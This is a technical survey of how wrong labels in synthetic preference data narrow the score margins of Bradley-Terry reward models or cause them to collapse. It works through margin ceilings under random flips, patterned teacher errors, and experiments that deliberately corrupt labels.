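# Label noise and collapse in reward models trained on synthetic preferences

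## Reward models, synthetic preferences and where wrong labels come from

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score meant to reflect human preference. Developers use reward models to train and steer large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, because people cannot read and grade every answer that training produces. A reward model learns to score from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the preferred one. Human annotators can supply the labels, but their time is expensive, so developers often use synthetic preferences, which are pairs where another model wrote the responses, chose the label, or did both. Some synthetic labels are wrong, and a reward model trained on them may rank responses less accurately, give them scores within a narrow range, or both.

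### What a reward model is for

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes uses of reward models at several stages of LLM development. Before fine-tuning, a developer can sample many answers, score them with a reward model and keep only the best as training examples. During policy training, the LLM (the "policy") writes answers and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. After training, a system can use the scores to choose among finished answers, as in best-of-N, where it samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score.

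*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a single reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train InstructGPT policies of all sizes. InstructGPT was OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Any error in the reward model's scores therefore reached every policy trained on them. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable.

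Zhong and colleagues also separate reward models that output a number from generative ones, which write a verdict in text. Score range and collapse concern the numerical models, and the generative ones matter here mainly as a source of labels.

### How comparisons become scores

Training a reward model usually starts from an existing language model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the standard conversion, which replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer. This new layer turns the network's internal vector at a marker position into a single number, the score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x.

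The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The probability that response A beats response B is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The difference between the preferred response's score and the other's is the margin. With y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the other, the loss on one pair is

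$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", response A explains how air scatters sunlight, response B claims that the sky reflects the sea, and the label marks A as preferred. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the predicted probability that A wins is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a margin of −1.5, a probability of 0.18 that B wins, and a loss of 1.70. The loss formula treats a wrong label the same as a correct one that the model has yet to learn, so training pushes the scores towards the label in either case.

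Adding 10 to both scores raises A from 2.0 to 12.0 and B from 0.5 to 10.5, but the margin is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this holds even when the added constant differs from prompt to prompt. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then c(x) cancels in every comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Only the margins between such responses are meaningful, so a score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better.

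Practitioners deal with the free constant by centring the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the mean score before reinforcement learning to stabilise training. Under this loss, only the offset of the raw scores is arbitrary, though the guide describes their scale as arbitrary too. Doubling the scores in the example to 4.0 and 1.0 keeps the responses in the same order, but it raises the margin from 1.5 to 3 and cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.05. The predicted probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring response rises from 0.82 to 0.95.

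### Five ways to make a synthetic preference

The simplest way to make synthetic preferences is to show an LLM two existing responses and ask which is better, in place of a human annotator. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the resulting reward model is used to train a policy. Zhong and colleagues trace RLAIF to a 2022 system that combined harmlessness labels from an LLM with helpfulness labels from people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* took prompts and response pairs that people had already judged and replaced the human labels with an LLM judge's. Since the text stays the same, the judge is the only new source of error. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *RMBoost* that many of a judge's mistakes occur in pairs where one response is better in some respects and worse in others, such as a summary that covers more of a post but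 gets one fact wrong.

A reward model can also do the labelling. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, set out the basic procedure, known as self-training:

1. Train a teacher on the preference pairs that already have labels.
2. Sample two responses to a prompt that has none.
3. Mark as preferred whichever response the teacher gives a probability above 0.5. This mark is a pseudo-label.
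4. Train a student on the original pairs and the pseudo-labelled ones together.

Pace and colleagues treat the LLM judge as a special case of this procedure, with a prompted LLM as teacher and no labelled pairs to begin with. They also warn that an imperfect teacher will often assign the wrong label. The typical problem with pseudo-labels is that the student is trained on the teacher's mistakes as if they were correct, and can end up confidently wrong. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) documents this for reward models that score music. The loss on held-out pseudo-labelled pairs stayed stable during training on pseudo-labels, while the loss on real preferences rose substantially. Accuracy changed much less, so the model was too confident in its mistakes on real data but was not making many more of them.

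Contrasting prompts produce preference labels without a judging step. The developer asks an LLM for a helpful answer and then, with a second prompt, for an unhelpful one, and labels the first as preferred without looking at either. The label is wrong whenever the LLM writes a decent answer to the second prompt or a poor one to the first. Shen and colleagues object that such prompts usually vary a single quality, so the pairs lack variety. Both responses also come from unusual instructions, so they may not resemble the answers that the reward model will later score.

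A fourth method edits an existing response. Shen and colleagues sample one answer, choose the label in advance, and ask an LLM to write a better or worse version to match it. In one of their examples, the LLM reduces a summary's coverage and accuracy. Only the edited response departs from the ordinary distribution, and the label is correct as long as the edit follows the instruction. Paraphrasing works similarly, except that the new text should be equal in quality and the pair may count as a tie. The typical error is an edit that fails or changes something else as well.

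Filtering and similarity further complicate the use of edited pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) keeps an edited pair only if a baseline model's predicted probability lies more than 0.2 away from the intended label. This concentrates training on pairs that the baseline finds uncertain or gets wrong, but the filter cannot distinguish those errors from wrong labels, so it cannot remove mislabeled pairs. The paper checks text quality separately. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of a training update depends on the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the network's internal vectors for the two responses. Nearly identical texts have nearly identical vectors, so the update is weak even when the model ranks them the wrong way round.

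Preference pairs can also be made without writing any text. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents responses. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses embeddings into a smooth space and reconstructs them from it, and then samples new pairs close to existing ones. This assumes that a point near a good response is also good. Where that assumption fails, the label is wrong, and nobody can find the error by reading the pair because it has no text.

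Researchers disagree about how noisy these methods are relative to one another. Shen and colleagues say that contrasting prompts produce fewer labelling errors than LLM judging. Pace and colleagues, in a comparison table, mark both methods, as well as human feedback, as not "low noise". Each group was presenting a rival method, and the table contains ticks and crosses rather than measured error rates.

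### Flips, biases and disagreements

Most controlled experiments use random flips, the easiest error to produce. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual protocol, which is to choose a fixed share of pairs (the flip rate, ε) uniformly at random and swap the preferred and rejected responses in each. The researchers intend the swaps to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations, but a uniform draw is as likely to flip a pair with an obvious winner as one that experts would argue about.

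Randomising a label is different from flipping it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) includes tests that randomise a share of the training labels. In a choice between two responses, half of the randomised labels are correct by chance, so randomising 50% of the labels flips only 25% of them. Flipping 50% leaves no information. Two experiments that both report "50% noise" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

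Other labelling errors are systematic, as when a labeller consistently favours longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and overconfidence, along with biases towards the style of particular models and towards answers in a certain order. The study measured the models' scores, not labels made with them, but a teacher with such a bias would presumably pass it on to its pseudo-labels, and collecting more of them would only repeat it.

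Instance-dependent noise is label error whose probability depends on the prompt and the responses. Length bias produces it, because a labeller that favours longer answers is right when the better answer is longer but often wrong when it is shorter. The errors need not consistently favour one kind of response. Zhao notes that pairs with very similar responses tend to get noisy labels, and those errors can favour either response.

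Shen and colleagues model wrong labels formally, assuming that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Their model therefore cannot represent length bias, but it does show why the same flip rate distorts some pairs more than others. Suppose raters would choose response A over B 98% of the time, and a judge reverses 10% of labels at random. B then wins in 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6% of the labels, compared with 2% in clean data. In Shen and colleagues' terms, training on the judge's labels is equivalent to training on clean data in which each label favoring B counts 5.8 times. If raters split evenly between A and B, the weight is exactly 1, and the reversals change nothing on average.

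An even split among raters is not a labeling error. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values among the influences on real labels, and only some of these cause mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer A, the correct margin is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and a reward model that gives A a much larger margin is overconfident. Disagreement also limits pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. On pairs that split 60 to 40, even a perfect model agrees with a single rater only 60% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes it impossible to tell a label caused by fatigue from one that reflects real disagreement.

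### Range compression and collapse

The output range of a reward model is the spread of scores it gives across responses, measured for example by their standard deviation. The scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant, so a standard deviation over many prompts mixes differences between responses with differences between constants. Margins between responses to the same prompt avoid this because the constant cancels.

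Range compression is a narrowing of the range of a reward model's scores, whether or not the ranking changes. For example, if three answers to one prompt score 3, 1 and −2, from best to worst, dividing by ten gives 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Pairwise accuracy and the answer chosen by best-of-N stay the same, but the predicted probability that the best answer beats the second falls from 0.88 to 0.55. Scores of −2, 1 and 3 would be a different failure, because the ranking is reversed while the range stays as wide as it was originally.

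Collapse is range compression so strong that the scores no longer separate good responses from bad ones and accuracy falls. Scores of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 for the same three answers would be an example. This definition follows an observation in *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of reward models for simulated robot control rather than language. Adding unfiltered pseudo-labelled pairs gave the reward model a "notably narrow prediction range" and made it clearly less accurate than a model trained on the few labelled pairs alone. *LEASE* attributes this "training collapse" to errors in the pseudo-labels. The narrow range and the lost accuracy appeared together in this experiment, but they may not always do so. Harm to a policy trained on the scores has to be measured separately.

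"Collapse" has other meanings in related work. "Reward collapse" can refer to an effect of ranking-based training in which, late in training, the distribution of rewards becomes identical for every prompt, even though some prompts are open-ended and others have one right answer. "Model collapse" is the degradation of language models trained on text that language models wrote. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses "distribution collapse" for a policy that loses fluency and diversity as training maximises its reward, which can happen even when the reward is sound.

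## What wrong labels do to the scores in theory

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, random label errors should narrow a reward model's margins by an amount that is easy to calculate. Errors that follow a pattern the model can learn should produce wider margins. Ranking accuracy can stay the same or fall in either case.

### The ceiling on margins

Suppose that raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that random flips then reverse a share ε of the labels. The calculation used earlier for a judge that reverses 10% of labels gives the observed probability that A is marked as preferred:

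$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

With plenty of data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed one, so the fitted margin is log(q/(1−q)). Even if every rater prefers A, q only reaches 1−ε, and the fitted margin cannot exceed

$$m_{\max} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This ceiling is derived from the loss, not measured. The derivation assumes that flips are equally likely on every pair and that the reward model can fit each pair's margin independently of the others. The table gives the ceiling and shows what happens to two true margins.

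| Flip rate ε | Ceiling on the fitted margin | A true margin of 1 becomes | A true margin of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, a true margin of 3 means that raters choose the better response 95.3% of the time. At a flip rate of 20%, the labels favour it only 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.2 = 77.2% of the time, so the margin shrinks to log(0.772/0.228) = 1.22. Adding clean labels reduces this shrinkage. If a developer mixes equal numbers of clean labels and pseudo-labels, and 30% of the pseudo-labels are randomly flipped, the overall flip rate is 15% and the same true margin becomes 1.49.

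*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same shift in probability for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the log-sigmoid loss to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) also points out that flipped labels bias the log-odds of a preference, which are the margin in a Bradley-Terry model.

The margin has a ceiling because correct and flipped labels push it in opposite directions. If a pair has an obvious winner, a current margin of 3 and a flip rate of 0.2, each correct label pushes the margin up with a strength of only 1 − σ(3) ≈ 0.05, because the model already predicts it. Each flipped label pushes the margin down with a strength of σ(3) ≈ 0.95. Correct labels are four times as common, but their combined push is still much weaker, so the margin falls until the two sides balance at 1.39.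 Liang and colleagues criticise the DPO loss because it gives the most weight to the labels that most strongly contradict the model's predictions, some of which are wrong.

Large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a true margin of 0.5 becomes 0.30, about 60% of its original size, while a true margin of 6 becomes 1.38, or 23%. Margins near zero shrink by a factor of about 1−2ε, while large ones end up close together just below the ceiling. A reward model trained on flipped labels can therefore still score a slightly better answer higher, but it gives nearly the same margin to a clear win as to an overwhelming one.

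Rescaling all reward differences equally has a different effect from flipping labels at random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) varies the noise in simulated preferences with a temperature, a number that divides every difference in reward before the sigmoid. Doubling the temperature halves every difference, so a labeller who was right 90% of the time on some pair is now right 75% of the time. A flip rate of about 0.19 would lower accuracy on that pair by the same amount. On a pair where the labeller was right 99% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers accuracy to 91%, while the flips lower it to 81%. Raising the temperature puts no ceiling on the margins and preserves the ratios between them.

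### Pairs keep their direction, but margins stop adding up

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula for q gives

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

When ε is below 0.5, q is on the same side of 0.5 as p, so the better response is still preferred in most of the labels and gets the higher fitted score. Compression alone therefore need not lower pairwise accuracy, but the ranking reverses when ε is above 0.5.

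*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model used to select responses only has to order them correctly, so any increasing function of the true scores will do. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that, with enough data, label noise doesn't change the best ranking for a classifier trained to rank positive examples above negative ones.

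Random flips do not quite meet Sun and colleagues' condition, though, because they apply an increasing function to each margin rather than to each score. Suppose that A beats B by a true margin of 3 and B beats C by 3, so that A beats C by 6. At a flip rate of 0.2, the labels imply margins of 1.22, 1.22 and 1.38. The first two add up to 2.43 before rounding, not 1.38, so no single set of scores can match all three margins.

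The fitted scores have to be a compromise among the three comparisons. If the comparisons are equally common, the loss is lowest with margins of 0.90, 0.90 and 1.80. The largest margin, between A and C, exceeds the ceiling of 1.39 because that ceiling strictly applies only to a pair fitted on its own. The three responses keep their order. When the data compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their share of wins, and uniform flips shrink the differences between those shares without reordering them.

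With less balanced data, even uniform flips can reverse a ranking. Let a fourth response, D, beat C by a true margin of 7, which makes D better than A by 1. If D is compared only with C, its fitted lead over C is 1.38, just under the ceiling. If A is linked to C only through B, A's fitted lead over C is 2.43. The reward model therefore scores A above D, even though most labels for each compared pair still favour the better response. This is again a derivation, and it treats each response's score as a free number, whereas in a real reward model a neural network ties the scores of similar responses together.

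Preference datasets are closer to the unbalanced case. Sun and colleagues note that a dataset with N responses typically has only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. Ranking N players reliably from their results alone takes on the order of N log N comparisons. Reward models can work with fewer because they predict scores from features of the text, but this also makes most of their rankings indirect. Experiments are needed to determine how much the mismatch reduces a trained network's accuracy.

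### How accuracy falls

When there are few labels, flips make the majority more likely to be wrong, because they weaken the signal and leave the sampling noise almost unchanged. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time. At a flip rate of 0.4, only 52% of labels favour A on average. With 100 independent labels for this comparison, the majority favours B about 2% of the time when the labels are clean and about a third of the time after the flips.

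The lead shrinks by a factor of 1−2ε, and halving a sampling error takes four times as many labels, so the number of labels needed grows as

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

That is 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 0.2, 6.25 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor from a bound on how far a trained policy falls short of the best one. Their proof assumes a simple policy class, training data that cover the relevant features, and a loss corrected for a known flip rate. They extend the corrected loss to reward models, but the bound is for policies.

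The derivations above describe the limit of unlimited data, but reward models have far more parameters than labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) suggests that results for unlimited data may not reflect practice when samples are few relative to parameters. One version of its training method was better at preserving the true preference probabilities in the limit but did worse in preliminary experiments.

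**Errors concentrated on certain pairs.** An average flip rate can hide a group of pairs on which most labels are wrong. Suppose a judge favours long answers so strongly that it reverses 70% of the labels on pairs where the better answer is much shorter. A true margin of 3 on those pairs becomes −0.76. If these pairs make up 10% of the data and every other label is clean, the overall flip rate is only 7%, but the reward model ranks 10% of pairs the wrong way.

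Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that if the probability of a flipped label varies from case to case but always stays below one half, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on noisy labels also makes the fewest on clean ones. This guarantee weakens as the highest flip probability, ρ, approaches one half. A classifier's excess error on clean labels can be up to 1/(1−2ρ) times its excess error on noisy ones, which is a factor of 10 when ρ is 0.45.

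Their result also covers only whether a probability is above or below one half. Any other threshold shifts with the flip rate. Suppose two pairs each have a true probability of 0.9. The observed probability is 0.74 for the pair with a flip rate of 0.2 and 0.86 for the pair with a flip rate of 0.05. A confidence filter set at 0.8 would drop the first pair and keep the second, though raters are equally sure about both.

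The guarantee also assumes that the classifier can take any form, while a reward model can only express preferences as differences between scores, so flip rates below one half can do harm too. Suppose A is better than B by a true margin of 0.5, B is better than C by 3, and all three pairs are compared equally often. If 40% of the labels for A against C are flipped and no other labels are, A still wins most of its comparisons with B and with C. But the flips turn so many of A's wins over C into losses that the best-fitting scores put B above A by 0.17. Limits on the network can do damage even when the noise is uniform. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio in which symmetric flips left linear models little better than random guessing. That result covers a family of convex losses that includes the log-sigmoid loss.

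Human errors seem to follow a milder pattern. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators make more mistakes when one response is only slightly better than when it is much better. If the flip rate were 0.2 on slight preferences and 0.02 on strong ones, the ceiling for the strong ones would be 3.89 instead of 1.39, so the reward model would keep most of its range. Menon and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, noise that peaks on the most uncertain cases preserves both the order of the probabilities and their direction. This is not guaranteed with a length-biased judge, because it can be wrong about pairs that people find easy.

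In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that one-sided and symmetric label errors are equivalent for reward models, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. If the first response is truly better in 80% of pairs, and a labeller is always right about those but wrong about half of the rest, the effect on the loss is the same as that of a uniform flip rate of 0.1. A labeller who favours whichever response comes first therefore affects the loss no more than one who makes symmetric errors at the same overall rate.

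The noise model does not cover one of the paper's own examples, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. This annotator is wrong 100% of the time when GPT-3.5 gave the better answer, but the noise model requires an error rate below one half. The errors also depend on which model wrote the text. If GPT-4 gives the better answer 80% of the time, the overall error rate is 20%, but a reward model that learns to recognise GPT-4's style can reproduce every mistake.

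The ceiling on the margin depends on the reward model averaging over many similar pairs, some labelled correctly and some flipped. With one label per pair, a large enough network can memorise each label separately. The observed frequency for a single pair is then 0 or 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the labelled direction. Margins on the training pairs, including flipped ones, grow without limit, and the errors can spread to similar responses in new data.

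Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that reward models tend to memorise noise in this way. They split the expected loss on a response into a clean part with weight 1−ρ and a wrong part with weight ρ, where ρ is the chance that the response's label is wrong. They conclude that wrong labels dominate training where ρ is high. The decomposition is correct, but it averages over possible labels, so it does not show that a network memorises individual mistakes. For binary labels, the clean part also has the larger weight whenever ρ is below one half. Memorisation also requires a limited number of labels and a network flexible enough to fit them all.

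Even before a model memorises its training labels, a high loss does not reliably identify a wrong one. For DPO, Liang and colleagues calculate how close the model's probabilities must be to their best-fitting values to guarantee that a correctly labelled pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. With a 30% flip rate and raters who favour the better response 60% of the time, the gap must be under 4 percentage points.

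### When the errors have a pattern

A trained teacher labels the same pair the same way every time, so its mistakes are not random flips. If it assigns a probability of 0.55 to the longer of two answers being better, the pseudo-label records only that the longer answer won, and so do the labels on all similar pairs.

If a student can learn the teacher's pattern, there are no contradictory labels to limit its margins. They keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large scores takes effect, and they grow in the wrong direction wherever the teacher is wrong. The student becomes more confident than the teacher, while its accuracy only approaches the teacher's. With the teacher's probabilities as training targets instead of its hard labels, the loss would be lowest at the teacher's own margins, so widening them further would not reduce it, although the student would still learn the teacher's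 errors.

Suppose that every pair has a true margin of 3, and compare two cases. In the first, random flips reverse 30% of the pseudo-labels. In the second, the teacher always mislabels a recognisable 30% of pairs and labels the rest correctly. The values below follow from the loss if the student can tell these two groups of pairs apart.

| Clean labels : pseudo-labels | Random flips: margin on every pair | Patterned errors: margin where the teacher is right | Patterned errors: margin where the teacher is wrong |
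|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.49 | 3.72 | −0.09 |
| 1 : 3 | 1.09 | 4.42 | −1.16 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.76 | grows without limit | grows without limit in the wrong direction |

Random label flips shrink every score margin but leave the ranking intact. Patterned errors at the same overall rate widen most margins and put 30% of pairs in the wrong order. A healthy-looking range of scores is therefore not evidence that the labels were good.

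Clean labels can correct the teacher, but only if most of the labels on the pairs it gets wrong end up favouring the better response. With a true margin of 3, clean labels must make up a little over half of the labels on those pairs. Where raters favour the better response only 60% of the time, clean labels must make up more than 83%, because 40% of them favour the worse response.

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the student can predict the errors. Biases towards length or a familiar style are easy to predict from the text, and so are mistakes the teacher makes because it shares the student's architecture and training data. The student can learn these errors and repeat them confidently. Some other mistakes look random to the student, such as those from quirks of the teacher's random initialisation or from features the student does not represent, and these compress margins in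 the same way as flips. Most teachers presumably make both kinds of mistake, so one student can have narrow margins on some pairs and confident errors on others.

The two results mentioned earlier fit this account. Errors that the student could not predict should narrow the range of scores, as in *LEASE*, and predictable errors should cause overconfidence, as in *CMI-RewardBench* on real preferences. Neither result alone is enough to identify the mechanism. Compression by itself would not reduce accuracy, so the accuracy loss in *LEASE* needs a further explanation, such as too few clean labels.

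### Randomness that belongs in the scores

The Bradley-Terry model already contains randomness, which has a different effect from added label flips. In Sun and colleagues' account, each annotator judges consistently but has personal biases, and the randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. If the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

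Without flips, minority labels become rare as the quality gap grows. They make up 4.7% of labels at a true margin of 3 and 0.25% at a margin of 6. Adding flips at a rate of 0.2 raises the share at a margin of 6 to 20%. The Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the randomness that exists without flips and uses it to estimate the margin. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural Bradley-Terry model recovers the true score differences under smoothness conditions and with enough comparisons. The loss doesn't account for flips, so flipped labels make the responses appear closer in quality than they are.

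The randomness built into the Bradley-Terry model can be large. Sun and colleagues consider a prompt whose response quality follows a normal distribution. When the variance is 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, only about 67.5% of labels agree with the true order of the two responses. The loss can still recover the true margins from these labels, whereas flips at a rate of one third would cap the margins at 0.69. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law for how the achievable gain in true reward grows with the number of comparisons. The law has the same form whether the better response is always labeled as preferred or the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The noise changes only a constant in the lower bound.

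If the labels have no randomness, so that the better response is always labeled as preferred, the best-fitting margin is infinite, however small the real difference in quality. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and colleagues, who warn that DPO can overfit for this reason when preferences are deterministic.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that human disagreement also narrows the margin between two responses, because a Bradley-Terry model has no other way to represent it. The model assumes the same amount of random variation around every score, so an even split of votes can mean only that the responses are equally good. It cannot represent a response that some people love and others hate. Their alternative gives each response a variance as well as a mean score. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling every mean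 and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The method therefore adds rough quality labels for individual responses.

Disagreement among raters can produce the same labels as flips. Suppose that 80% of raters favour A by a margin of 3, and the other 20% favour B by the same margin. A then wins 0.8 × 0.953 + 0.2 × 0.047 = 77.2% of the labels, which gives a fitted margin of 1.22. The result is the same if all raters favour A by 3 and 20% of the labels are flipped. A margin of 1.22 accurately reflects how often a randomly chosen rater prefers A in the divided population, but understates the strong consensus in the other.

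To restore the lost range, one could take the majority vote of five independent raters, which would raise the fitted margin from 1.22 to 2.41 in both populations. This brings the margin closer to the true value of 3 if the minority labels are mistakes, but if they are real preferences, it makes the reward model overconfident and hides the minority's view. Asking the same raters again would help distinguish the two, because random mistakes change from one occasion to the next and settled preferences mostly do not.

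## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

The most direct way to study the effect of wrong labels is to add them deliberately. Researchers corrupt a known share of the training labels in an existing preference dataset, train a reward model on the result, and test it on pairs that keep their original labels. As the share of random errors rises, ranking accuracy falls slowly, but margins can shrink much sooner. Errors that depend on response length can lower accuracy far more than random errors at the same rate.

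### Random and shifted ratings

*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports results by category for a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on HelpSteer2. In this dataset, human annotators rate each pair of responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (the first is much worse) through 0 (the two are about equal) to +3 (the first is much better). In one test, the researchers replaced between 25% and 100% of the ratings with levels drawn at random.

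The flip rate is lower than the percentage of ratings randomised, because a random rating can still favour the better response. Of the seven levels on this scale, three favour the better response, three favour the other, and one is a tie. Randomising half of the ratings therefore makes about 21% of them favour the worse response and turns 7% into ties. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set of preference pairs with four categories, and the average on a second test set, RM-Bench.

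| Ratings randomised | Ratings turned the wrong way | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.597 |
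| 100% | 43% | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Randomising a quarter of the ratings lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on RewardBench but did not lower it on RM-Bench. Accuracy approached the 50% expected from guessing only when every rating was random. With half of the ratings randomised, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on Safety and 9.2 points on Chat Hard. The paper suggests that safety preferences give a clearer signal, which survives more noise.

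The Reasoning scores do not fall steadily as noise increases, which suggests that small differences in score may mean little. They fall to 0.619 with half of the ratings randomised, rise to 0.724 with three quarters randomised, and are still 0.668 when the ratings contain no information. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so some of this may be chance variation between training runs. A model trained on noise would also beat guessing if it favoured a surface feature that often accompanies right answers.

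Accuracy on RM-Bench fell less, partly because it started lower. With the original ratings, the model scored only 0.558 on mathematics, 0.515 on code, and 0.418 on the pairs the benchmark classes as hard. With half the ratings randomised, accuracy fell from 0.873 to 0.826 on safety pairs and from 0.669 to 0.633 on chat.

A second test moved ratings one level up or down. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, and RM-Bench accuracy between 0.647 and 0.673, even when the researchers shifted every rating. They call this noise systematic and compare it to an annotator who consistently overrates or underrates differences. However, they picked the direction at random for each label, which creates no consistent bias. A shift also never reverses a preference, since +1 can become +2 or 0 but not −1. The test therefore shows that a reward model can remain accurate when ratings of strength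 are inexact, but it provides little evidence about the effect of wrong preferences.

Both tests used the paper's own loss, which learns the boundaries between rating levels, so the results may not hold for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When trained on the original ratings, a Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench, while a model trained with the paper's loss made 282.

### Why accuracy holds up

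In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped preference labels and trained reward models on them with the standard loss. They used four base models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and four public preference datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The researchers conclude that flips make little difference until they reach 30–40% of the labels.

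Reporting the accuracy a model keeps as a percentage of its original accuracy somewhat understates the damage from label noise, because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 92% of it ends at about 64%, which means it has lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

Accuracy may not fall further because preference datasets can lose a lot of data without much harm. As derived earlier, learning with a 30% flip rate takes about 6.25 times as many labels, so the flips act like throwing away 84% of the data. In the same paper, Shen, Sharma and Qin found that dataset size mattered most on SafeRLHF, where doubling the training set raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7% on average, depending on the base model. Cutting the data by a factor of 6.25 is about 2.6 halvings, which would lower accuracy by roughly 6–12%. The measured losses on SafeRLHF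 at 30% flips were 6–15%. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that random flips reduce accuracy mainly by making the dataset effectively smaller.

### Margins under rising noise

Accuracy alone cannot reveal range compression. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured margins as well as accuracy. Wu trained plain Bradley-Terry reward models on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 human-labelled training pairs, and flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The base models were DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five random seeds per condition) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters, three seeds per condition).

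Wu fitted a curve to the mean margin on 8,552 held-out pairs and estimated the flip rate at which the margin halved. The estimates were 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% at a flip rate of 30% and reached chance only at 50%.

The margins moved towards zero and did not reverse. On the original labels, the model ranked 39% of test pairs correctly with high confidence. At a flip rate of 50%, it ranked almost none correctly with high confidence, but confident mistakes had not become more common. The ceiling on margins predicts this behaviour for random flips.

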